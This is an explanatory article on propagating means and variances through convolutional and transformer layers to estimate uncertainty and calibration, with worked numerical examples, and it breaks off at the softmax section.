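# Propagating weight and input uncertainty through convolutional networks for robustness and calibrated confidence

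## What problem is carrying uncertainty through a network meant to solve?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits. Ordinary neural network classifiers have two weaknesses: their confidence often exceeds their accuracy, and their predictions change too easily when noise or an attacker alters the image. Moment propagation is a technique that its developers offer as a remedy for both. In an ordinary network, each pixel value, learned weight and intermediate result is a single number. Since the 1990s, researchers have also built networks in which some of these quantities are probability distributions. Such a network computes a mean and a variance for every intermediate result and carries both from the input to the output, where the variance is used to measure how uncertain the prediction is. The technique is called moment propagation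 because statisticians call means and variances moments.

### What a convolutional classifier computes

A convolutional neural network (CNN) starts from an array of pixel values. The first layer slides small grids of weights, known as kernels, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at every position. A nonlinear function then acts on each sum. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative values with zero. Pooling layers shrink the result, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window. After several rounds of this, a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, produces one score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

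$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ is the prediction, and practitioners usually read the value of that $p_k$ as the classifier's confidence.

The softmax output has the form of a probability, but nothing in the formula ties it to how often the classifier is right. It depends only on the gaps between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a softmax value of 0.67. Doubling all three raises the value to 0.87, and doubling them again raises it to 0.98. The predicted class stays the same, so doubling the logits on every image would raise a network's confidence without changing its accuracy. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) describes the softmax as little more than a smooth way of picking the largest score, one that ranks the classes without measuring how certain that ranking is. The paper's supplement shows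 misclassified photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, for which the softmax confidence was still high.

Training itself widens the gaps between the correct logit and the others. The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Even after a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the loss can still fall if the correct logit moves further ahead. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trace overconfidence to this effect in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared LeNet, an old 5-layer network, with a 110-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the ResNet was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy.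 In one training run, the ResNet's test error fell from 29% to 27% while its negative log-likelihood on test images got worse, meaning that its probabilities became poorer as its accuracy improved.

Far from the training data, overconfidence follows from the mathematical form of the network. A network of ReLU, convolutional and pooling layers divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As $\alpha$ grows, the scaled input $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there. The gaps between logits then grow linearly with $\alpha$, and the softmax value of one class tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for almost every $x$ in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear function in a region.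 They note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and $\alpha$ cannot grow without limit.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with its frequency of being right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

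$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set contains enough predictions at each exact value of $p$ to check this, so the usual measure sorts predictions into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence in a bin, weighted by the number of predictions in it:

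$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images and $|B_m|$ the number that fall in bin $m$. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images and its confidence takes only three values:

| Confidence | Images | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of images × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 |
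| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.065 (6.5%). It is larger than the 5.5-point difference between average confidence (85%) and overall accuracy (79.5%) because the ECE adds absolute differences, so the classifier's underconfidence on the last hundred images increases the total instead of offsetting the overconfidence elsewhere.

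The ECE depends on the choice of bins, which *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists among the most frequent complaints about it. In the example, merging the two lower groups into one bin cuts the ECE from 6.5% to 5.5% without changing any prediction. The ECE is also biased upward. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Ten predictions at a perfectly calibrated 0.8 contain exactly eight correct ones only about 30% of the time, and any other count registers as error. This bias shrinks as the test set grows, so the same model scores better on more images, a weakness that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists. Small differences in ECE between two networks therefore mean little unless both are measured with the same bins and test images.

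### Selective prediction and robustness

Many applications need a classifier that can decline to answer, so that a doctor or a second sensor can handle the hard cases. Selective prediction means returning a prediction only when the confidence exceeds a threshold. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) gives the standard definitions of coverage, the fraction of inputs on which the model makes a prediction, and selective risk, the average loss on those inputs, which for a classifier is usually the error rate. Varying the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it (AURC) summarizes performance in one number, where lower is better.

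The classifier in the table has an error rate of 20.5% at full coverage. If it answers only at confidence 0.75 or above, it covers 90% of the images with an error rate of 18.3%, and at 0.95 or above it covers 60% with an error rate of 10%. Replacing its three confidence values with the true accuracies, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.60, would reduce the ECE to zero, but the groups would stay in the same order, so the error rate at each level of coverage would not change. Assigning a confidence of 0.795 to all 1,000 images would also give an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for deciding which images to hand over.

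Selective prediction thus depends on ranking images by how likely the prediction is to be correct, while calibration depends on the confidence values themselves. Temperature scaling, the standard fix for overconfidence, mostly changes the values. It divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out images, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this leaves accuracy unchanged. With more than two classes it can change the order of some images, but the effect tends to be small. In *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) found that it cut a ResNet's ECE on ImageNet photographs from 3.48% to 1.34% but moved the AURC only from 6.26 to 6.28. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) concludes more generally that recalibration that preserves order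 does little for ranking, and that richer features or combining several models help more.

The separation also appears outside classification. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct scenes from images and attach a confidence to each pixel. All seven ranked the errors within an image correctly, but all were overconfident wherever the true geometry was available for comparison. A correction with two constants per model and dataset removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

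Robustness is another separate property. A robust classifier keeps its accuracy when noise corrupts the image or an attacker deliberately changes the pixels, regardless of the confidence it reports. A digit classifier that is right on 98% of clean images with an average confidence of 0.98 may be perfectly calibrated on them and still misclassify most images after a small deliberate change. A classifier can also remain calibrated under noise without being robust to it, if its accuracy falls to 50% and its confidence drops to match. Evidence for one of these properties is therefore not evidence for the others, and papers on moment propagation do not always distinguish them.

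### Weight uncertainty and input uncertainty

The distributions in these networks can describe two kinds of uncertainty. Weight uncertainty is a probability distribution over the network's weights. It arises because many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well but disagree on other images, and more training data narrow it. Input uncertainty is a probability distribution over the pixel values. It represents sensor noise or other corruption, which a larger training set cannot remove from a particular photograph. In the wider literature, uncertainty that more data would reduce is called epistemic, and noise in the observations is called aleatoric.

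Gast and Roth model uncertainty only in the input. They assume that white Gaussian noise has corrupted every pixel, and they keep the weights fixed. They leave out model uncertainty because, they argue, observation noise matters more in many vision tasks and a distribution over the weights would add many parameters. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018), which adopts their method, also distinguishes networks with random inputs and fixed weights from Bayesian networks with random weights.

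Input noise with an average of zero can still change a network's average output, because a nonlinear function's average output generally differs from its output for the average input. A ReLU that receives −1 and 1 equally often has an average output of 0.5, but its output for the average input, 0, is 0. In *Feed-forward Uncertainty Propagation in Belief and Neural Networks*, Shekhovtsov, Flach and Busta (2018) added many samples of Gaussian noise to one image, ran a trained LeNet on each noisy version and compared the average output with the output for the clean image. The two can differ considerably, and carrying a mean and a variance through the layers came closer to the true average than the clean image's output did.

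One calculation can handle both input and weight uncertainty, because a layer treats variance in its input the same way whether that variance came from the pixels or from the weights of an earlier layer. Even if the image is fixed, random weights make the first layer's output random, so every later layer has uncertain inputs as well as uncertain weights.

### Averaging over the weights

Probability theory prescribes what to do with weight uncertainty. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. One begins with a prior distribution $p(\theta)$, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give the posterior distribution $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, which assigns more probability to weights that explain the training labels well. The prediction for a new image $x$ is then an average over all possible networks, each weighted by its posterior probability:

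$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

The posterior predictive integral averages a network's predictions over the posterior distribution of its weights, so the resulting confidence reflects uncertainty about those weights. If half of the posterior probability lies on weights that give "cat" a softmax value of 0.98 and the other half on weights that give it 0.30, the average is 0.64. A single network from the first half would give 0.98.

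Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network of useful size. In *PremiUm-CNN*, Dera, Bouaynaya and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the stacked nonlinear layers, which leave no formula for the integral, and to the very large number of weights. Even for a network with 25,000 weights, which is small by current standards, a grid with ten values for each weight would require $10^{25{,}000}$ runs. The posterior cannot be computed exactly either, because its normalising constant is another integral over all the weights.

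Practical methods therefore approximate twice. During training, they replace the true posterior with a simple distribution $q(\theta)$, usually a Gaussian with its own mean and variance for each weight. At test time, they approximate the average over $q$ in one of three ways.

The mean network, an ordinary network with every weight set to the mean of its distribution, requires the least computation, with one pass per image. It discards the variances, so the weight uncertainty learned during training has no effect on the prediction.

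Monte Carlo sampling draws $M$ sets of weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ from $q$, runs the network with each and averages the predictions:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

The estimate approaches the exact average over $q$ as $M$ grows, but its random error shrinks only with the square root of $M$, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. Gast and Roth considered such methods too slow for uses like autonomous driving. Eight years later, Wieczorek and colleagues still regarded repeated sampling as the main obstacle to using Bayesian networks at test time.

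Moment propagation computes the mean and the variance or covariance of each layer's output from those of its input, in one forward pass. It uses the variances that the mean network discards and avoids the repeated runs that sampling requires. Wieczorek and colleagues put the computation needed for their version at two to three ordinary passes. The method is approximate because a nonlinear layer's output is not Gaussian even when its input is, and because most versions ignore the correlations between units. Unlike sampling error, the resulting errors do not shrink with more computing time, and they can build up from layer to layer.

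### How the method developed

The basic formulas predate modern image classifiers. In *Variational Learning in Nonlinear Gaussian Belief Networks*, Frey and Hinton (1999) studied networks in which the hidden units, rather than the weights or pixels, are random variables, and worked out the mean and variance of a unit's output when its input is Gaussian. Their main purpose was to discover structure in unlabelled images, but they also classified handwritten digits of 8 × 8 pixels by training one network for each digit. Gast and Roth take their formulas for rectified units from this work, as do Wieczorek and colleagues, while some other methods use a simpler approximation.

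Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015), in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, moved the uncertainty into the weights by giving each one its own Gaussian distribution. A forward pass carries means and variances to the output and computes the probability of the observed target. A backward pass then updates each weight's mean and variance. Their networks were fully connected and predicted a single number, so the method did not yet apply to image classification. In 2018, Gast and Roth applied moment propagation to convolutional networks, but only for input uncertainty. Early in 2019, Anqi Wu and colleagues published deterministic variational inference, which trains a distribution over the weights without sampling them. This method was also limited to fully connected networks, and it supported only two types of activation function.

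In the same year, Dera, Rasool and Bouaynaya (2019) applied uncertain weights to convolutional networks in *Extended Variational Inference for Propagating Uncertainty in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They placed Gaussian distributions over whole kernels and carried means and covariances through convolution, activation, pooling and fully connected layers. They approximated each activation function by its tangent at the mean, which works for any smooth activation. The 2021 PremiUm-CNN paper added a more accurate approximation, which passes a set of carefully chosen points through each activation function, and extended the tests from digits and small photographs to radar images and brain scans. Work since then has turned to larger models. Wieczorek and colleagues apply moment propagation to ResNets and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models.

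### The claims to be tested

Dera and colleagues report that their networks lose less accuracy than ordinary CNNs, and less than Bayesian CNNs that rely on sampling, when random Gaussian noise or an adversarial attack corrupts the test images. In an adversarial attack, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss to find a small change that produces a wrong prediction. It is not obvious why learning distributions over the weights would protect against either, since those distributions express a shortage of training data, while the noise and the attacks alter the pixels. A network may also appear to resist an attack only because its gradients have become uninformative, which defeats the attacker's method without making the predictions more stable.

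The claim about confidence is that propagated uncertainty matches accuracy better than the softmax output of an ordinary network. Wieczorek and colleagues test this directly, using expected calibration error (ECE) and coverage at a fixed error rate. The papers by Dera and colleagues instead rely on evidence that output variance rises with noise. A rising variance may be useful, but it does not give the probability that a prediction is correct or show that a classifier is calibrated.

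A rising variance may be enough to serve as a warning, though. Dera and colleagues give the example of a medical system that is shown a tumour of a shape absent from its training data and ought to return a high uncertainty along with its diagnosis. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. Good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee a warning on unfamiliar ones. In the audit of 3D reconstruction models, a fully optimised confidence output was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames. For moment propagation to provide the warning, the variance must rise on unfamiliar images, and most on those that the network gets wrong.

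## How do a mean and a variance pass through each layer?

Moment propagation needs a rule for computing the output mean and covariance of each type of layer. The diagonal of a covariance matrix contains the variance of each variable, and the other entries measure how strongly each pair of variables varies together. Convolutional and fully connected layers only multiply and add, so their output mean and covariance can be computed exactly if the weights are independent of the inputs. ReLU, max-pooling and softmax need an approximation, and the published methods differ mainly in which approximation they use.

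The true distribution after several layers has no simple form. Gast and Roth therefore use assumed density filtering, an older technique for tracking uncertain quantities over time. After each layer, they replace the true distribution with the closest Gaussian whose entries are independent, and pass that Gaussian to the next layer as if it were exact. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The closest such Gaussian has the same means and variances as the true distribution, so computing those two quantities is enough.

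A single unit with two inputs is enough to follow most of the rules by hand. Its inputs have means 1 and 2 and a variance of 0.04 each. Its weights have means 0.5 and −0.2 and a variance of 0.01 each. All four quantities are independent. The mean network would compute 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.1, without a variance.

### Convolution of a fixed image

To write a convolution as one matrix product, copy the pixels under the kernel at each position into one row of a matrix $X$, and stack the kernel's weights into a vector $w$. The outputs at all positions are then $z = Xw$. Dera and colleagues start from this form. If the kernel has mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and the image is fixed, then

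$$\mathbb{E}[z] = Xm, \qquad \text{Cov}[z] = X \Sigma X^\top$$

Both are exact, and $z$ is Gaussian if $w$ is, because a linear function of a Gaussian vector is Gaussian.

Take a row of three pixels with values 1, 2 and 3, and slide the example's two weights along it. The kernel fits in two positions, over the patches (1, 2) and (2, 3):

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Xm = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X\Sigma X^\top = 0.01\, XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & 0.08 \\ 0.08 & 0.13 \end{pmatrix}$$

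When all weights in a kernel have the same variance, the output variance is that variance times the sum of the squared pixel values. Doubling every pixel therefore quadruples the output variance, whether or not the brighter image is harder to classify. The off-diagonal entry of 0.08 corresponds to a correlation of 0.99 between the two outputs. The weights are independent of each other, but both positions use the same weights, so a weight above its mean raises both outputs.

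### Uncertain inputs and uncertain weights

From the second layer on, the inputs are random as well. Write $b$ for the vector of inputs to a unit, with mean $\mu_b$ and covariance $\Sigma_b$, and $w$ for its weights, with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma_w$. Split each into its mean and a deviation, $b = \mu_b + \varepsilon$ and $w = m + \delta$, and multiply out:

$$w^\top b = m^\top \mu_b + m^\top \varepsilon + \delta^\top \mu_b + \delta^\top \varepsilon$$

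The term $m^\top \mu_b$ is a constant and equals the output mean. The other three terms average to zero and are uncorrelated with each other, because the weights and inputs deviate independently. Their variances therefore add up:

$$\text{Var}[w^\top b] = m^\top \Sigma_b m + \mu_b^\top \Sigma_w \mu_b + \text{tr}(\Sigma_w \Sigma_b)$$

The trace, written tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dera and colleagues use this formula for fully connected layers and for every convolution after the first. In the example its terms are:

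| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $m^\top \Sigma_b m$ | Uncertainty in the inputs, scaled by the mean weights | 0.0116 |
| $\mu_b^\top \Sigma_w \mu_b$ | Uncertainty in the weights, scaled by the mean inputs | 0.0500 |
| $\text{tr}(\Sigma_w \Sigma_b)$ | The extra spread when a weight and its input deviate together | 0.0008 |
| Sum | Output variance | 0.0624 |

The output has mean 0.1 and variance 0.0624. Its standard deviation is about 0.25, two and a half times the mean, so the sign of the output is uncertain. The sum of products is not exactly Gaussian, because the product of two Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, but its mean and variance are correct.

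For one weight and one input, the formula reduces to the rule for a product of two independent variables. Shekhovtsov and colleagues also use that rule for dropout, a training technique that switches units off at random by multiplying each one by 0 or 1.

If all the weights and inputs are independent, only the diagonals of the covariance matrices matter. Wieczorek and colleagues then write the output variance as

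$$\sigma_y^2 = \sum_i \left[ (\sigma_{w,i}^2 + m_i^2)\, \sigma_{b,i}^2 + \sigma_{w,i}^2\, \mu_{b,i}^2 \right] + \sigma_{\text{bias}}^2$$

where the last term is the variance of the unit's additive constant, its bias, if that is random too. The formula makes a convolution easy to implement with ordinary software. One convolution applies the mean kernel to the means. Another applies the kernel $\sigma_w^2 + m^2$ to the variances, and a third applies the kernel $\sigma_w^2$ to the squared means. Adding the results of the last two gives the variance.

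Two units with separate weights that read the same uncertain inputs have correlated outputs, with covariance $m_i^\top \Sigma_b m_j$. For example, a second unit with mean weights 0.3 and 0.1 would have a covariance of 0.04 × (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0052 with the first. The weight variances don't contribute to this covariance because the two units' weights vary independently, although they do contribute when the outputs come from the same kernel at two positions, as in the matrix above.

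Most methods discard some or all of these covariances. Dera and colleagues keep the covariances within each feature map, which is the output of one kernel at all positions. When they join the maps into one vector for the fully connected layer, they set the covariances between different maps to zero. This is exact after a first layer with a fixed image, but only approximate in deeper networks, where all kernels share the same uncertain inputs. Gast and Roth keep only the variances, as do Wieczorek and colleagues.

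*Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives an example of how treating units as independent can make the computed variance far too small. A layer copies one input of variance 1 into $m$ units, and the next layer averages them. The average equals the input, so its variance is 1. A method that treats the copies as independent computes a variance of $1/m$, or 0.01 for 100 units.

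### Input-only and weight-only propagation

Input-only propagation treats the weights as fixed, so $\Sigma_w$ is zero and only the term $m^\top \Sigma_b m$ remains, which is 0.0116 in the example. *Uncertainty Propagation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tzelepis and Patras, 2021) implements this with two convolutions. The first applies the usual kernel to the means, and the second applies the squared kernel, without a bias, to the variances. The network needs no new weights because the second kernel is computed from the first.

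Gast and Roth use the same rule and add only one number to an existing network, the assumed variance of the pixel noise. They set it to 0.0001, a standard deviation of 0.01. To keep the computation numerically stable, they also add 0.0001 to every variance in every layer, so the output variance comes from both the assumed pixel noise and these added constants.

Weight-only propagation treats the image as fixed, so $\Sigma_b$ is zero in the first layer and only $\mu_b^\top \Sigma_w \mu_b$ remains. In the example, this term is 0.05, which matches the first diagonal entry of $X\Sigma X^\top$. From the second layer on, the variance calculation needs all three terms.

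Dera and colleagues treat the image as fixed in the first layer, for simplicity, although their formula for later convolutions could handle random pixels. This matters for their claims about noise. Suppose that noise of variance 0.04 corrupts each of the example's two pixels. The network treats the corrupted values as exact, so the variance it computes is 0.01 times the sum of their squares. On average over the noise, that sum is 1² + 2² + 2 × 0.04 = 5.08, and the computed variance is 0.0508. A calculation that included the pixel noise would give 0.0624. The computed first-layer variance therefore rises with noise only because noise increases the average squared pixel value. It omits the larger effect of the noise, the 0.0116 that passes through the mean weights.

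### ReLU by the first-order rule

The example's unit now passes its output, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.0624, to a ReLU. The first-order rule, also known as the Delta method, replaces the activation function $g$ with its tangent at the mean:

$$g(z) \approx g(\mu) + g'(\mu)(z - \mu)$$

The tangent is a straight line, so the output mean is $g(\mu)$ and the output variance is $g'(\mu)^2 \sigma^2$. The covariance of two units is multiplied by the product of their slopes. The original version of Dera and colleagues' method uses this rule.

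The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. When the input mean is 0.10, the first-order rule therefore leaves both the mean and the variance of 0.062 unchanged.

Suppose the kernel also covers a patch with values −1 and −2, which can occur because many networks first subtract an average from the pixels. The output mean at that position is −0.1, and the variance is again 0.0624. The slope is now 0, and the first-order rule gives a mean and variance of zero. Yet a Gaussian with mean −0.1 and variance 0.0624 is positive with probability 0.34, so about one in three sets of weights and inputs would produce a positive output.

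The next layer does not restore the deleted uncertainty. An input whose mean and variance are both zero adds nothing to any of that layer's three variance terms, so the uncertainty of the weight that multiplies it is lost too. If every ReLU in a layer received an input with a negative mean, any variance in the next layer would have to come from random biases.

Dera and colleagues argue that the first-order rule may be good enough for ReLU because it is approximately piecewise linear. The argument holds when nearly all of the distribution lies on one side of zero. For a mean of 1 with the same variance, zero is four standard deviations away, and the tangent matches the function almost perfectly. The argument fails for distributions that spread across zero, as both distributions in the example do.

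The choice of activation function affects how serious the failure is. Dera and colleagues used ReLU in their network for handwritten digits but exponential linear units (ELU) in their plain networks for CIFAR-10 photographs. An ELU replaces a negative value $z$ with $e^z - 1$ instead of zero, so its slope there is $e^z$. The first-order rule then keeps 82% of the variance at a mean of −0.1 and 0.25% at a mean of −3. The variance shrinks gradually as the mean becomes more negative, whereas with ReLU it drops to zero as soon as the mean is negative.

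### ReLU by the exact-moment rule

The exact-moment rule uses the true mean and variance of a ReLU whose input is Gaussian. To find them, integrate over the positive half of the distribution, since the negative half contributes only zeros:

$$\mu_y = \int_0^\infty z\, \mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu, \sigma^2)\, dz = \mu\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\, \phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

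Here $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function, so $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$ is the probability that the input is positive. The same integral with $z^2$ in place of $z$ gives the average square, and subtracting $\mu_y^2$ leaves the variance. Wieczorek and colleagues write it compactly as

$$\sigma_y^2 = \sigma^2\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \mu_y (\mu - \mu_y)$$

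For the unit in the example, $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.40, $\Phi$ is 0.656 and $\phi$ is 0.368. The output mean is 0.1 × 0.656 + 0.250 × 0.368 ≈ 0.158. The output variance is 0.0624 × 0.656 − 0.158 × 0.058 ≈ 0.032.

| Mean before ReLU | Variance before ReLU | First-order mean | First-order variance | Exact mean | Exact variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0624 | 0.10 | 0.062 | 0.158 | 0.032 |
| −0.1 | 0.0624 | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 0.012 |

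The first-order rule overstates the variance of the unit with the positive mean by a factor of two and sets the variance of the other unit to zero. Under the exact rule, the unit with the negative mean still adds about 0.003 to the variance of the next layer's unit, through a weight with mean 0.5 and variance 0.01.

The two rules also compute the mean differently. Under the first-order rule, the output mean is $g(\mu)$ regardless of the variance, so the means at every layer, and therefore the predicted class, are the same as in the mean network. Under the exact rule, the output mean also depends on the variance. For example, if two ReLUs both have an input mean of 0.1, the one with the larger input variance has the larger output mean.

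The rule is exact only for a Gaussian input, and the inputs to later layers are only approximately Gaussian. The published formula is also worth checking before implementing the rule, because Tzelepis and Patras print a minus sign in the variance, before the term containing the density, where there should be a plus. In the example, this error would give a variance of 0.013 instead of 0.032.

Similar formulas exist for other activation functions. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small constant $c$ instead of setting them to zero. Gast and Roth obtain its moments by writing it as $\text{ReLU}(z) - c\,\text{ReLU}(-z)$ and applying the ReLU formulas to both parts. With $c = 0.1$ and a mean of −0.1, the example's exact output variance is 0.015. The first-order rule gives 0.0006, so the small slope on the negative side barely improves its estimate. Wieczorek and colleagues use exact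 moments for the GELU, a smoothed ReLU common in transformers.

A method that tracks full covariance matrices also needs the covariance between two outputs of an activation layer. Kuang and Lin give exact formulas for this covariance for ReLU, GELU and several other functions, whereas earlier work used approximations or an infinite series.

### Pooling

Average pooling is linear, with every weight equal to $1/n$ for a window of $n$ values, so it needs no new rule. The output mean is the average of the input means, and for independent inputs the output variance is the sum of the input variances divided by $n^2$. Averaging the example's two ReLU outputs, computed with the exact rule, gives a mean of 0.108 and a variance of 0.011.

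For max-pooling, which is nonlinear, Dera and colleagues take the largest mean in each window and its variance. They keep only the rows and columns of the covariance matrix that correspond to the selected values. For a window containing the two ReLU outputs, with means 0.158 and 0.058, the result is a mean of 0.158 and a variance of 0.032.

This rule treats the winner as known in advance. In reality, the unit with the smaller mean sometimes has the larger value, so the average of the maximum exceeds the larger of the two means. Gast and Roth instead use formulas for the maximum $C$ of two independent Gaussians $A$ and $B$:

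$$\mu_C = \theta\, \phi(\alpha) + \mu_A \Phi(\alpha) + \mu_B \big(1 - \Phi(\alpha)\big), \qquad \theta = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}, \quad \alpha = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\theta}$$

A similar expression gives the variance. For the example's window, the mean is about 0.201 and the variance about 0.019. If the two inputs are independent and Gaussian, keeping the winner's mean and variance understates the mean by a fifth and overstates the variance by more than half. Neither condition is fully met, because ReLU outputs are not Gaussian and neighbouring positions share a kernel.

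Larger windows need repeated pairwise maxima. Gast and Roth combine the values horizontally and then vertically. Earlier work by Jin and colleagues combined them in ascending order of their means, which reduces the approximation error, but Gast and Roth found that the order made no significant difference to performance.

### Normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each unit using its mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over a batch of training images, followed by a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. At test time these are normally stored constants, so the layer is linear and the rule is exact:

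$$\mu_y = \frac{\gamma\,(\mu_x - \mu_B)}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta, \qquad \sigma_y^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 \sigma_x^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the example's pooled output, with mean 0.158 and variance 0.032, enters a layer with a stored mean of 0.1, a stored variance of 0.04, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, the result has a mean of 0.29 and a variance of 0.80. The variance grows by a factor of 25 only because the layer changes the units of measurement, so raw variances from different layers, or from networks with different normalisation, are not comparable. During training, the batch statistics depend on the random activations, but Dera and colleagues treat them as constants then too.

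Layer normalisation, which transformers use, computes its statistics from the units of a single image. The divisor is then random even at test time. For a layer with $D$ units, let $s^2(x)$ be the variance across the units of one input vector. The simplest approximation evaluates $s^2$ at the mean input, which leaves the output means the same as in the mean network. Wieczorek and colleagues replace it with its expected value:

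$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] = \frac{D-1}{D^2} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \sigma_i^2 + s^2(\mu_x)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of unit $i$. The term with the sum reflects the fact that random deviations spread the units further apart. With the divisor fixed at this value, the layer becomes linear and the usual rules apply.

For the example's two inputs, with means 1 and 2, $s^2(\mu_x)$ is 0.25 and the expected value is 0.27. Normalising with the expected value gives means of −0.96 and 0.96 instead of −1 and 1. If the inputs had a variance of 1 instead of 0.04, the normalised means would be −0.58 and 0.58. Input uncertainty therefore moves the normalised means towards zero, which the simpler approximation does not capture.

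### Skip connections

A residual network adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, $y = x + h(x)$, so that the input can skip the block. The means simply add. The variances do not, because $h(x)$ depends on $x$:

$$\text{Var}[y] = \text{Var}[x] + \text{Var}[h(x)] + 2\,\text{Cov}[x, h(x)]$$

Wieczorek and colleagues treat the two branches as independent and omit the covariance term. Dera and colleagues apply the first-order rule to the whole block and compute $J \Sigma_x J^\top$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of slopes of $y$ with respect to $x$. In their experiments with an 18-layer ResNet, however, they replaced $J$ with the identity matrix. Taken literally, this passes the covariance through each block unchanged by the layers inside it.

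Kuang and Lin derive the covariance term exactly for a block with one activation layer. When the branch consists of a single ReLU applied to the same Gaussian $x$ as the skip connection, the covariance is $\sigma^2 \Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the input variance times the probability that the ReLU is active. For the example's unit before its ReLU, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.0624, the four treatments of $y = x + \text{ReLU}(x)$ give:

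| Treatment of the skip connection | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, with the covariance term | 0.258 | 0.176 |
| Independent branches, exact ReLU moments | 0.258 | 0.094 |
| First-order rule for the whole block | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| First-order rule with $J$ replaced by the identity | 0.200 | 0.062 |

Treating the branches as independent underestimates the variance by almost half here, but it can also overestimate it. If the block subtracts the ReLU, so that $y = x - \text{ReLU}(x)$, the two branches partly cancel and the true variance is only 0.012, while assuming independence still gives 0.094. The error is probably smaller in real blocks, because they contain several layers with their own random weights, which weakens the link between the branches, but a deep ResNet repeats the error many times.

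### Attention

Vision transformers use attention instead of convolution in most of their layers. In attention, each position of the image receives a weighted average of vectors, called values, from all positions. The network computes the averaging weights by comparing two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Both depend on the same uncertain input, so their product is quadratic in that input and the rule for linear layers does not apply.

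Wieczorek and colleagues follow earlier work by Rui Li and colleagues and use only the means of the queries and keys. This makes the matrix of averaging weights, $A$, constant, so variance passes only through the values. The output has mean $A\mu_V$, and its variance is the variance of the values multiplied by the squared entries of $A$. This leaves out uncertainty about which parts of the image the network should attend to.

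### Softmax

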